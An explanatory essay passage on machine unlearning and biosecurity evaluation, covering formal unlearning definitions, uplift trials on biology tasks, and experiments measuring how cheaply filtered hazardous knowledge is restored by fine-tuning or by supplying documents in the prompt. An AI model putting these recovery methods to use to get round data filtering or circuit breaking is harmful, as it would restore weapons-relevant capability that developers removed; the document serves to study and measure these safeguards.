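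A perfectly unlearned model would also get 90.5% right. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a model that meets this definition can often still get right the examples it was supposed to forget. To predict when this will happen, they use the memorisation score, the chance that a model gets an example right if it trained on that example, minus the chance if it did not. An ordinary photograph of a cat has a low score, while one mislabelled as a chair has a high score, since a model is unlikely to call it a chair without having seen that label.

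They point out that if every example in the forget set has a low score, the right way to meet the definition is to leave the model as it is. Suppose a developer wants to remove a review article about a pathogen, and fifty other articles in the training data cover the same material. The developer could change nothing and state, almost truthfully, that the model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the article. The same applies to every document used to train a model with differential privacy, because no single document made much difference to the model.

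### From one document to a whole subject

Differential privacy does extend from one record to several. Removing records one at a time multiplies the allowed factor by e^ε at each step, so for c records the factor is e^(εc). With ε at 0.1, the limit on an adversary who could guess the vault code once in 10,000 tries with the reference model rises as follows (taking δ as zero):

| Documents removed | Allowed factor | Greatest chance of getting the code |
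|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.011% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| 50 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 93 | 10,938 | no limit |

With 93 or more documents, the bound exceeds 100% and so no longer limits anything. A forget set for a whole subject is far larger. For a biology forget set of 24,453 documents, the factor has 1,062 digits.

Dwork and Naor expected this. They write that the bounds should "disintegrate with increasing group size", because statistical databases are meant for learning about large groups. A developer could try to compensate with a much smaller ε. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for 24,453 documents would take an ε of about 0.00004, which would add noise of about 24,453 documents to a simple count. That much noise would hide whatever a model could learn from a group of that many documents. It would also hide every harmless subject covered by as many documents, because differential privacy cannot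 distinguish a dangerous group of documents from any other.

This problem arises when a guarantee is built up one record at a time. It does not affect (ε, δ)-unlearning itself, because that definition treats the forget set as a whole. Retraining without all 24,453 documents meets the definition with ε and δ at zero, just as retraining without one document does. The developer still has to pay for the retraining and consider what the retrained model can infer from the remaining data.

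### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers need separate names for deleting particular data and removing a model's knowledge of a subject. They call the first task untraining, which the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning describes well. They keep the word unlearning for the second, which can also apply to a concept or a behaviour.

They sketch a definition for the second task. Let S_full be every example in the training data that shows the behaviour, and let the forget set S be some representative part of it. The unlearning procedure receives only S, but its result must be indistinguishable from

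A(D∖S_full)

which is a model trained without any example of the behaviour. If S happens to include all of S_full, the two tasks are the same. Otherwise the procedure has to generalise from the examples it has to the ones it lacks, as ordinary training does in the other direction. They deliberately leave open how to measure "indistinguishable".

Suppose the training data contain 50,000 documents on a subject and the developer has found 24,453 of them. Perfect untraining gives a model trained on the other 25,547, which can probably answer questions about the subject well. Perfect unlearning gives a model trained on none of the 50,000. The three-step proof works for either reference model because it doesn't depend on how the reference was produced. But the choice of reference affects how much an adversary can do with it, and so how much protection the same ε and δ provide.

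Methods designed for one task can fail badly at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers corrupted part of a training set and then tried to remove the effect of the corruption. Methods that worked when given all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when given only some. A common test, which checks whether an attacker can tell that a document was in the training data, can mislead in the same way. A model might pass it for every document in the forget set and still contain knowledge of the subject from training documents outside that set.

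The difficulty with the new definition is identifying S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody may be able to list every instance of a behaviour, and that a partial list doesn't determine which behaviour the developer means. For example, a dozen papers on growing influenza viruses could illustrate influenza research, virology or laboratory technique. People who work on a model that somebody else trained are often worse off, because they don't know which documents taught it what. Their forget set may not have been in the training data, and then leaving the model unchanged counts as perfect untraining.

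*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* makes the same point using weapons as the example. Removing every document that contains the word "weapon" would miss much of what the model knows, and a model may also infer things that no document states, as GPT-3.5 did with the unnamed cities. The documents about distances to City 50337 each contributed to the model's knowledge that it was Paris, so the reference model will still know the answer unless S_full includes them. But by the same reasoning, the S_full for explosives would include a general chemistry textbook, and removing everything that contributes to knowledge of explosives would remove chemistry.

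Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours for which a well-defined subset of the data exists. This excludes general capabilities such as edge detection in images, which a model may learn from almost any kind of example. Many dangerous skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, are probably closer to edge detection than to knowledge found in a specific set of documents. Developers who filter a subject out of the data before training come close to building A(D∖S_full) in practice, but they also have to decide which data belong to that subject.

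### A test that does without the reference model

Even when the forget set is clear, an outsider can't easily check an (ε, δ) guarantee, because it describes what would happen over many training runs and the developer usually releases one model. The reference model also doesn't exist unless someone trains it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* adds that a developer who can choose fresh random numbers for each check could in principle produce a convincing result without removing anything.

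Its alternative is the marginal unlearning principle, where "marginal" refers to what the forget set contributes beyond the retain set. An auditor tosses a fair coin. On heads he draws an input from the retain set, and on tails from a mixture of the retain and forget sets. He runs the model on the input and shows an observer only the output. The model satisfies ε-marginal unlearning if, for every possible set of outputs, the observer's odds of heads against tails stay between e^−ε and e^ε. With ε at 0.1, the observer can never be more than about 52.5% sure of either result. The auditor needs only the released model and the original data.

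The paper also proves that passing this test implies something about the missing reference model. Take the average output of each model over the original training data, and measure the distance between the two as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. This distance is at most the sum of three terms:

- one that depends on how well each model predicts the retained data
- one that depends on how much the outputs reveal about the coin
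- one for how differently the retrained model itself behaves on the retained data and on the mixture

The theorem is fairly weak with realistic numbers. If both models fall short of ideal prediction by 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the outputs reveal 0.01 nats of information about the coin, the first two terms are 0.14 each. The two models could then differ by 28 percentage points on some event, even without the third term.

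A more serious problem arises when the forget set is small. In practice, the paper replaces the strict condition with a limit on the mutual information between the output and the coin, and says that the mixture should reflect the relative sizes of the two sets. If the forget set is 1% of the training data, 99 of every 100 draws on tails come from the retain set, exactly as on heads, and the output can reveal at most about 0.005 bits about the coin. The original model, with nothing removed, would pass with a limit of 0.01 bits. Hazardous documents usually make up much less than 1% of a language model's training data. An auditor could raise their share in the mixture, and probably should. The strict condition avoids this problem, because an output that appears only when the input comes from the forget set would push the odds beyond any limit, but no auditor can check every possible set of outputs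 with a finite number of samples.

### Slightly altered inputs

To look for traces of removed photographs, Hsu and colleagues made many copies of each photograph in the forget set, added a little random noise to each copy, and counted how often the unlearned model and a retrained model still labelled the copies correctly. If the unlearned model was correct more often, they called the difference residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten photographs showed residual knowledge with changes too small for a person to notice.

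Further training on the retained photographs alone left about as much knowledge of the forgotten photographs as the original model had. Gradient ascent overcorrected, making the classifier wrong on 61% of the forgotten photographs, compared with 9.5% for a retrained model. On a smaller set of images, a method with a formal certificate came close to the retrained model on the usual measures, but it recognised the altered copies more often than the retrained model did.

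The proof covers anything an adversary does with a model, including showing it altered photographs. If a method achieved a small ε and δ, then over many runs its models could not recognise the copies much more often than retrained ones do. Some of the gap between any two particular models is chance, since two retrained models would also disagree about some copies, but chance would not explain a consistent gap in one direction. The certified values of ε and δ may be too loose to rule out such a gap, or the certificate may not apply. Hsu and colleagues point out that two common forms of certificate assume that training has a single best solution or settles into a single stable distribution, which may not be true of large neural networks.

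They also argue that some disagreement is inevitable. In a space with many dimensions, even a small region where two models disagree has a very large boundary, so a slight change to an input can easily move it into that region. But the chance of disagreement that their theorem guarantees depends on δ. With ε at 0.1 and δ at one in a million, the guaranteed chance is no more than about 1 in 48,000. The theorem therefore explains much less disagreement than the experiments found.

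Hsu and colleagues address this by fine-tuning the model to get the altered copies wrong while keeping its accuracy on the retained photographs. This brought the recognition rate close to the retrained model's for the smallest changes and below it for larger ones. However, penalising a wider neighbourhood around each photograph weakens the formal guarantee. They leave language models to future work. With text, it is harder to say what counts as a small change. The nearest equivalent is probably a reworded question, which can differ from the original in every word.

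## Naming the adversary and what it already has

Even if the developer's model matches the reference model perfectly, the thief with the note about the rowing club can still open the museum's vault, because either model can tell him when the club began. To promise anything about the code itself, the developer has to compare what people can do with the model to what they can do without it, as Dalenius's goal does. Dwork and Naor's proof rules out such a promise only if the promise covers every adversary, so the developer can try to specify which adversaries it covers and what they may already know.

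### Lists of secrets and beliefs

After their no-free-lunch theorem showed that no useful release is safe against every possible belief, Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, built a framework for promises that cover only some beliefs. An expert on the data, who doesn't have to be an expert on privacy, draws up three lists:

- potential secrets, which are statements that could do harm if someone learned whether they were true, such as "Bob has cancer"
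- pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart, such as "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS"
- the beliefs that adversaries may hold, each written as a probability distribution θ over the possible databases

The expert decides how much to hide by choosing the pairs. If the list pairs "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but does not pair "Bob is healthy" with "Bob is not healthy", the agency may reveal that Bob is ill but not which illness he has.

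A method of release M satisfies the definition, with parameter ε, if for every possible output ω, every listed pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, and every listed θ that gives both secrets some chance of being true,

Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ]

The inequality must also hold with the secrets swapped, which limits how far the release can shift an adversary's odds in either direction. If ε is 0.1 and he thinks beforehand that cancer is three times as likely as AIDS, afterwards he will think it between 2.7 and 3.3 times as likely.

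The museum's developer could list all 10,000 codes as secrets and pair each with every other. Suppose the only belief on the third list is that every code is equally likely and unrelated to the rowing club. A model that lacks the code but still gives 1874 as the founding year then satisfies the definition with ε at zero. Now add the thief, who believes that the code is the founding year. Under that belief, the model is certain to answer 1874 if the code is 1874 and certain not to if the code is 1875, so no value of ε is large enough to satisfy the definition. The developer must either leave the thief off the list, in which case the definition gives no protection against him, or include him and remove the founding year from the model.

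The adversary doesn't have to be sure of his note. Suppose someone hears the retired guard's story in the pub and gives it a 1% chance of being true. Before he consults the model, he considers 1874 and 1875 equally likely codes, at about 0.018% each. After the model gives him the founding year, he puts 1874 at 1.01% and 1875 at 0.0099%, so the odds have moved from even to 102 to 1. Covering him would take an ε of at least 4.6, although his beliefs differ from the listed ones only by a 1% suspicion. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that an expert who lists a single belief, or leaves out reasonable ones, will produce a bad definition, and they rely on the expert's judgement to prevent this.

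### A scrubbed database

Suppose Facebook published the exact average income of its users. This would violate differential privacy, because someone who knew the incomes of all users but one could work out the last by subtraction. As Bassily, Groce and colleagues point out in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (2013), nobody knows that much about millions of people. Their framework lets a data publisher account for what the adversary doesn't know.

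The agency lists a class Δ of joint distributions over the data X and the adversary's auxiliary information Z. It also lists pairs of functions, priv and alt. In each pair, priv(X) is what the agency wants to protect, such as one person's record, and alt(X) is a scrubbed version of the data, such as the database without that record. The method passes if, for every distribution in Δ, a simulator that sees only alt(X) can produce an output almost indistinguishable from the real release. An adversary's beliefs about the person after the real release are then close to what they would have been after a release that left the person out. The scrubbed version can leave out more than the information being protected. For example, a school could ask that a study reveal no more about any one pupil than it would if the whole school had stayed out.

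If Δ contains every distribution, the standard version of this definition is the same as differential privacy. With a smaller Δ, an agency can sometimes publish exact figures. Bassily and colleagues prove this for a sum of independent records, each spread over a limited range, when the adversary knows some of them. The probability that the protection fails decreases exponentially with the number of records he doesn't know. The protection works well if he knows a thousand of a million users' records, but not at all if he knows every record except his victim's.

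A guarantee in this framework also covers anyone with less auxiliary information than the adversaries on the list, so the agency needs only a realistic upper limit on what people know. Pufferfish lacks this property. In an example from the paper, the records in a database are either all close to +1 or all close to −1, and the agency publishes which. Someone who already knew the sign learns almost nothing, but someone who didn't know it learns the approximate value of everyone's record. The release therefore violates Pufferfish only for the less informed person. It satisfies coupled-worlds privacy for both, since the agency would have published the same sign without any one person's record.

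The paper counts the sign as a legitimate finding, like the link between smoking and cancer. For a developer worried about pathogens, alt(X) would have to leave out every document on the subject, and it would again be hard to decide which documents those are.

Bassily and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only if some distribution in Δ adequately describes the data as the attacker sees them. If a real adversary falls outside Δ, for example because he bought a payroll file that the agency thought was secure, no weaker version of the guarantee applies. Other releases from the same data cause a similar problem. The paper proves that two releases are safe together if the first stays private against someone who has a simulated copy of the second, and the second stays private against someone who has the first. Whoever specifies Δ must therefore foresee the other release.

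### What a model's answers reveal

Glukhov and colleagues carry the idea over to a language model that answers questions, and call it information censorship. Their adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question q. Write A for the set of forbidden answers, p(a) for the probability he gives to answer a before he consults the model, and p(a | h) for the probability he gives it after a series of exchanges h. The leakage is

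Σ p(a | h) × log [p(a | h) / p(a)], summed over the answers a in A

Multiplying by the final belief keeps small chances from counting too much. If an adversary's confidence in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 has the same ratio but leaks only 0.03 bits, because he is still almost certainly wrong. The sum covers only forbidden answers, so convincing him of a harmless wrong answer leaks nothing, whereas ordinary mutual information would count his new certainty as leakage.

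The developer specifies a class Φ of starting beliefs that an adversary might hold. A mechanism that controls what users see is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if, for every adversary with starting beliefs in Φ and any k questions he asks the model, the expected leakage is at most ε.

If each answer leaks at most ε by itself, k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. With a limit of 0.01 bits per answer, 700 questions could yield all 7 bits that the thief lacks. The extra term is zero if the answers are fixed or independent once the forbidden answer is known, but it can also be the whole leak. Suppose a note says that the first digit of the code is the last digit of the sum of two clubs' founding years. The reader learns nothing about that digit from either year alone, so ε is zero for each question, but can work it out from both.

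One mechanism that meets the definition gives the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, much like the coin-toss survey. The value of t is ε divided by the most that a single answer could leak to anyone in Φ. A real answer would raise the thief's confidence in 1874 from 1/128 to 1, a leak of 7 bits. To hold his expected leakage over 1,000 questions to 0.07 bits, the model could answer only one question in 100,000, which would leave honest users with that fraction of its usefulness. If Φ held every possible belief, t would be zero, because the possible leak has no upper limit when an adversary's starting confidence can be arbitrarily close to zero.

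Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for any mechanism of this kind. Take an honest user with a question of her own, and measure the model's usefulness to her by how many bits one exchange tells her about its answer. This is at most

ε + min [H(her answer | forbidden answer) + gain on permitted answers]

The minimum is over all forbidden questions and all adversaries in Φ. The first term in the brackets measures how uncertain her answer would remain to someone who knew the forbidden answer. The second measures how much the exchange strengthens an adversary's belief in permitted answers to the forbidden question.

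How much a historian can learn about the rowing club's founding year depends on Φ. If Φ includes the thief, then under his beliefs the code determines the year, and the reply doesn't make him more confident of any other code. Both terms are zero, so the historian can learn at most ε. If Φ contains only people who see no connection between the vault and the club, the first term is the full 7 bits and the theorem doesn't restrict her at all. A vaccine researcher who needs the same growth temperature as somebody who wants to grow the virus as a weapon is asking the forbidden question, so she learns almost nothing whichever adversaries the developer lists.

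### People instead of beliefs

Nobody can write down the beliefs of everyone who might use a model, so AI companies and safety researchers recruit people of a specified kind, give the model to some of them, and compare their results with those of the rest. The difference is called uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gain due to the model over what people could achieve with other publicly available research or tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Marginal risk applies the same comparison to release decisions, measuring how much harm the model makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow.

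An uplift trial resembles the definition of semantic security, with a control group in place of the simulator. Random assignment gives the two groups similar auxiliary information on average. The class of adversaries is the people who met the recruitment criteria, and the trial produces an estimate instead of a proof.

### Trials on biology tasks

Early studies, which tested models from 2023, found that access to a language model gave people little advantage. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an OpenAI study with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage for people with GPT-4 over people with only the internet. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model.

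*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which was the main measure.

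That is weak evidence that the models were useless. Before the trial, the researchers planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

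Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested work done at a computer and found a far larger effect. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The groups were smaller and less uniform than in the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on long problems, either with models throughout or without them throughout. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models alone often did better than novices using them.

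The two results may differ because handling cells is harder to learn from text than answering questions about them. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Bad advice also played a part. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original count. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that earlier models made, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

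Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran a bigger study on an unreleased model. Their 527 non-experts wrote plans for mass-casualty scenarios in four fields. In biology, 45 people planned with the internet and then revised their plans with the model a day later, 45 had only the internet, and 49 had the model from the start. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and worth at least a tenth of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The model gave material uplift in the radiological field but not in biology or the other two. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a further test the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

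In the biology part of the study, specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of cases. This does not establish whether the model added anything, because participants without it could find much of the same material on the internet.

### OpenAI's comparison with other open models

When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it compared the model with other models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that they gave more weight than in earlier releases to the change in harmful capability relative to existing technology, because a developer can do little about a model once its weights are public. They considered an adversary who has technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.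 To simulate this adversary, they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own closed model o3. It scored about the same as o3 or below it on most of OpenAI's biology tests. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it beat DeepSeek's model by about 3 to 5 points. They concluded that the release carried "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models".

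OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision to release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both, and for the second it noted that on most evaluations another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss.

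The comparison was uneven because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. They acknowledge that this understates what the other models could do at worst. If so, the true margin was smaller than measured, which supports their conclusion. But the tests measure how well models answer questions, and a gap of a few points is weak evidence of how many more people could carry out a dangerous procedure.

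### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a procedure has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A trained microbiologist can do nine of them but has never managed the tenth, and a beginner can do only two. If a model explains the tenth step and three easier ones, the microbiologist goes from certain failure to success, while the beginner can now do six steps and still fails. A trial that counted completed procedures would therefore find no uplift among beginners and the largest possible uplift among microbiologists. If the model explained only the nine easier steps, neither would finish, but the beginner would have learned far more.

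Hong and colleagues think expertise matters because trained people can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next, while novices often can't. The ceilings on participants' expertise in these trials therefore limit what the trials can show. Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have taken at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, and excluded anyone who had finished a life sciences degree. Zhang and colleagues compared novices with experts but gave the experts no models, so the study can't show which group would gain more.

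Novices may also be the wrong group to test for some models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint proposal by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so they expect the risk from lowered barriers to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. If they are right, a trial of novices on such a model leaves out the people most likely to misuse it.

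Naming a group also doesn't protect against its unusual members, because a trial measures an average. Suppose one person in 500 knows something that makes the model decisive, as the note does for the thief. A trial group of 77 has an 86% chance of including no such person, so the trial can correctly find no average uplift and still miss the risk. Information censorship limits how much leaks to the worst-case adversary, so it would have to cover that person if their beliefs were in Φ.

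### When the baseline moves

In both the laboratory trial and the computer-based one, the control group had the internet without AI, and the researchers kept AI summaries out of its search results. If Zhang and colleagues had given their control group a slightly older model of nearly the same quality, most of the fourfold advantage would have disappeared, even though the tested models would have been no less capable.

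OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models uses those models, which are already public, as its baseline. It can help show whether gpt-oss makes things worse, but not how much any of these models helps someone who would otherwise have none of them.

The baseline can change during a single study. SecureBio's tests for OpenAI left out Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 because both were released after the analysis was complete.

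An assessment that depends on the baseline can change even if the model doesn't. If a developer withholds a model because it would give novices substantial uplift, and a competitor then publishes an equally capable one, the first developer's model no longer provides any uplift by this measure. If two developers published equally capable models on the same day, each could truthfully say that its release made no difference given the other's, even though the two releases together gave the public the full capability.

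Verdicts can also become too lenient with time. Hong and colleagues warn that people will get better at using models, and that tools built around a model may help them more than the model does alone. Tse and colleagues also point out that deployment can change a model's risk a great deal even when its capabilities stay the same. They recommend setting the triggers for concern more conservatively before an open release, because a developer can't take back published weights if a new trial finds more uplift.

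### Many small steps

Each release may add too little to matter while the total becomes large. Suppose non-experts with only the internet write plans that score 20 out of 100 on average, and each new open model raises the score by 9 points. Gupta and colleagues count a gain as material only if it reaches 10 points, so no single release would qualify.

| Tools available to the public | Average score | Gain over the previous row | Gain over the internet alone |
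|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 20 | | |
| Internet and model A | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| Also model B | 38 | 9 | 18 |
| Also model C | 47 | 9 | 27 |
| Also model D | 56 | 9 | 36 |

None of the four releases is material compared with what was already public when it came out. Compared with the internet alone, model B and every later model are material, even one that adds nothing to D. A developer deciding whether to publish D needs the first comparison, because withholding D would not remove A, B or C. A government deciding whether the sequence of releases has gone too far needs the second. Using only the first comparison lets the total grow without limit, and using only the second blames the latest developer for what earlier ones did. Developers could report both, and regulators could limit the total as well as each step.

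Models that provide no uplift separately may provide it together. Suppose model A can supply one half of a procedure and model B the other half, and neither half is useful alone. A trial comparing B with the internet would find no uplift, and so would an earlier trial of A. A trial of B would detect the combined effect only if its participants also had A. Bassily and colleagues' theorem on combined releases imposes the same condition. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants several models at once, so their trial could detect such combinations but can't show how much each model contributed.

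## How much outside help restores removed knowledge

An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model as its developer released it. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, and anyone can put documents into a prompt, so knowledge that seems missing in a trial may be easy to restore. A developer who knew how much data, computing power and money that takes could state those amounts and promise that the knowledge is unavailable to anyone with less.

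### The price of recovery

The recovery cost C(M, Z, q) is the least that an adversary with data Z must spend to raise a model M to performance q. The developer promises that this cost is at least some amount c. For instance, the developer might promise that nobody with only public web pages and less than $10,000 can get the model above 40% on a certain biology test.

Extra data never raises C, because the adversary can ignore it, and a higher target q never lowers C. If training a new model from scratch on Z would reach q, C is at most the effort of that training. C is close to zero when Z contains the answer and the model can read it. In the vault story, Z is the note about the rowing club, and C is the effort of asking one question.

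Experiments can show that C is low but not that it is high. An attack that succeeds for $80 proves that C is at most $80, but if an $80 attack fails, a better one might still work for $5. Encryption has the same weakness, since nobody has proved that the usual schemes are hard to break, but their designers can lengthen the key until every known attack is too expensive to carry out. Developers have no comparable way to keep removed knowledge out of a model.

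### A document in the prompt

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology related to weapons from the training data and then tried to restore that knowledge in the models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their filter looked for 6,178 technical terms. Its strict form dropped every document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the main training collection. Its milder form passed those documents to a small classifier that decided which to drop. The baseline was a model trained in the same way on unfiltered text.

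The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives the scores before any attack. The model in the table was trained on data that went through the strict filter for most of training and the milder one for the final stage. Guessing would score 25% on all three tests.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, choosing among four answers | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, judging each answer separately | 36.3% | 26.8% |
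| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% |

Filtering removed half of the model's above-chance score on the first test and most of it on the second, with almost no loss of general knowledge. The baseline was weak, though, because the team stopped training it once it scored 50% on the original version of the biology test.

To test whether the filtered models could use the missing information if given it, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Experts were meant to know the answers unaided, while other people were meant to find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract and almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. The post compares this to document search that always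 finds the right page. A real adversary would have to find that page, but wouldn't need to change the weights or pay for more than a query.

The team could block this by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Models with both defences did badly on the questions even when given the abstract. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt.

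### Fine-tuning on what the filter removed

The same team fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, going through them twice over about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed below the baseline, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps. EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness. It doesn't expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data, but hopes that resistance is enough against people who have little such data.

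O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone able to run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the data to be the larger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing, and concludes that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100. This goes further than the evidence, because the $50 run recovered only part of the removed knowledge and the experiment didn't measure what recovering the rest would cost. Still, a single attack took about ten hours on a top-end chip, while training one of the 6.9-billion-weight models took about 15,600.

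Maiwald and colleagues measured full recovery in protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as text models learn to predict words. Biologists use them to judge which mutations a protein can tolerate. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. For each size, they trained one model on all the proteins and others on collections without the viral ones. The strictest filter also removed proteins closely related to the viral ones.

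Filtering reduced larger models' performance on viral proteins more, because those models would have learned more from the missing data. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation between predicted effects of mutations on viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

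The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as unfiltered models of the same size. At 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The price is a range because the team tested the models only at intervals. At the same hourly rate, recovery cost about $15 at 650 million weights and less than $2 at 150 million. Matching the largest unfiltered model at predicting mutations, instead of at filling in sequences, cost only about $16 to $23.

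Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovery could become an obstacle for much larger models. It rose roughly in proportion to size between 650 million and 3 billion weights. If that trend continued, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost between $5,000 and $8,000, which would deter a hobbyist but hardly a well-funded group. This is a long extrapolation from a few models, each trained only once. The estimates also leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. That is reasonable for protein sequences, since most are public, but less so for unpublished laboratory methods.

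### Raising the price

Besides filtering out documents on a subject, a developer can use them to train the model against it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained text models with up to 1.03 billion weights on web pages from which they had filtered out medicine, their harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical pages. The attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

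The table below shows the results for the largest models. The middle column gives the increase in loss compared with an unfiltered model. Loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the right answer.

| Method | Extra loss on medical questions before the attack | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual medical words | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
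| Filtering documents, then representation misdirection | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Recovering the removed knowledge took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression during training as after filtering alone. That factor grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million weights. Representation misdirection left the model showing the least knowledge before the attack, but recovery took only about 1.5 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

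All these amounts are small. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of what the model saw in training. Every method eventually failed. Stronger suppression helped at first, but beyond a certain point it damaged the model's general ability and added little resistance.

Filtering stopped working after 100,000 tokens in *DETER* but still partly worked after 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference probably comes from what each experiment counted as recovery. *DETER* tested whether a model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one, which may take little more than the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and a model can pick those up quickly. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to specialists' questions, which require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation, because their suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the merely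 filtered ones after catching up on medical text. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different tests and the models also differed in size and subject.

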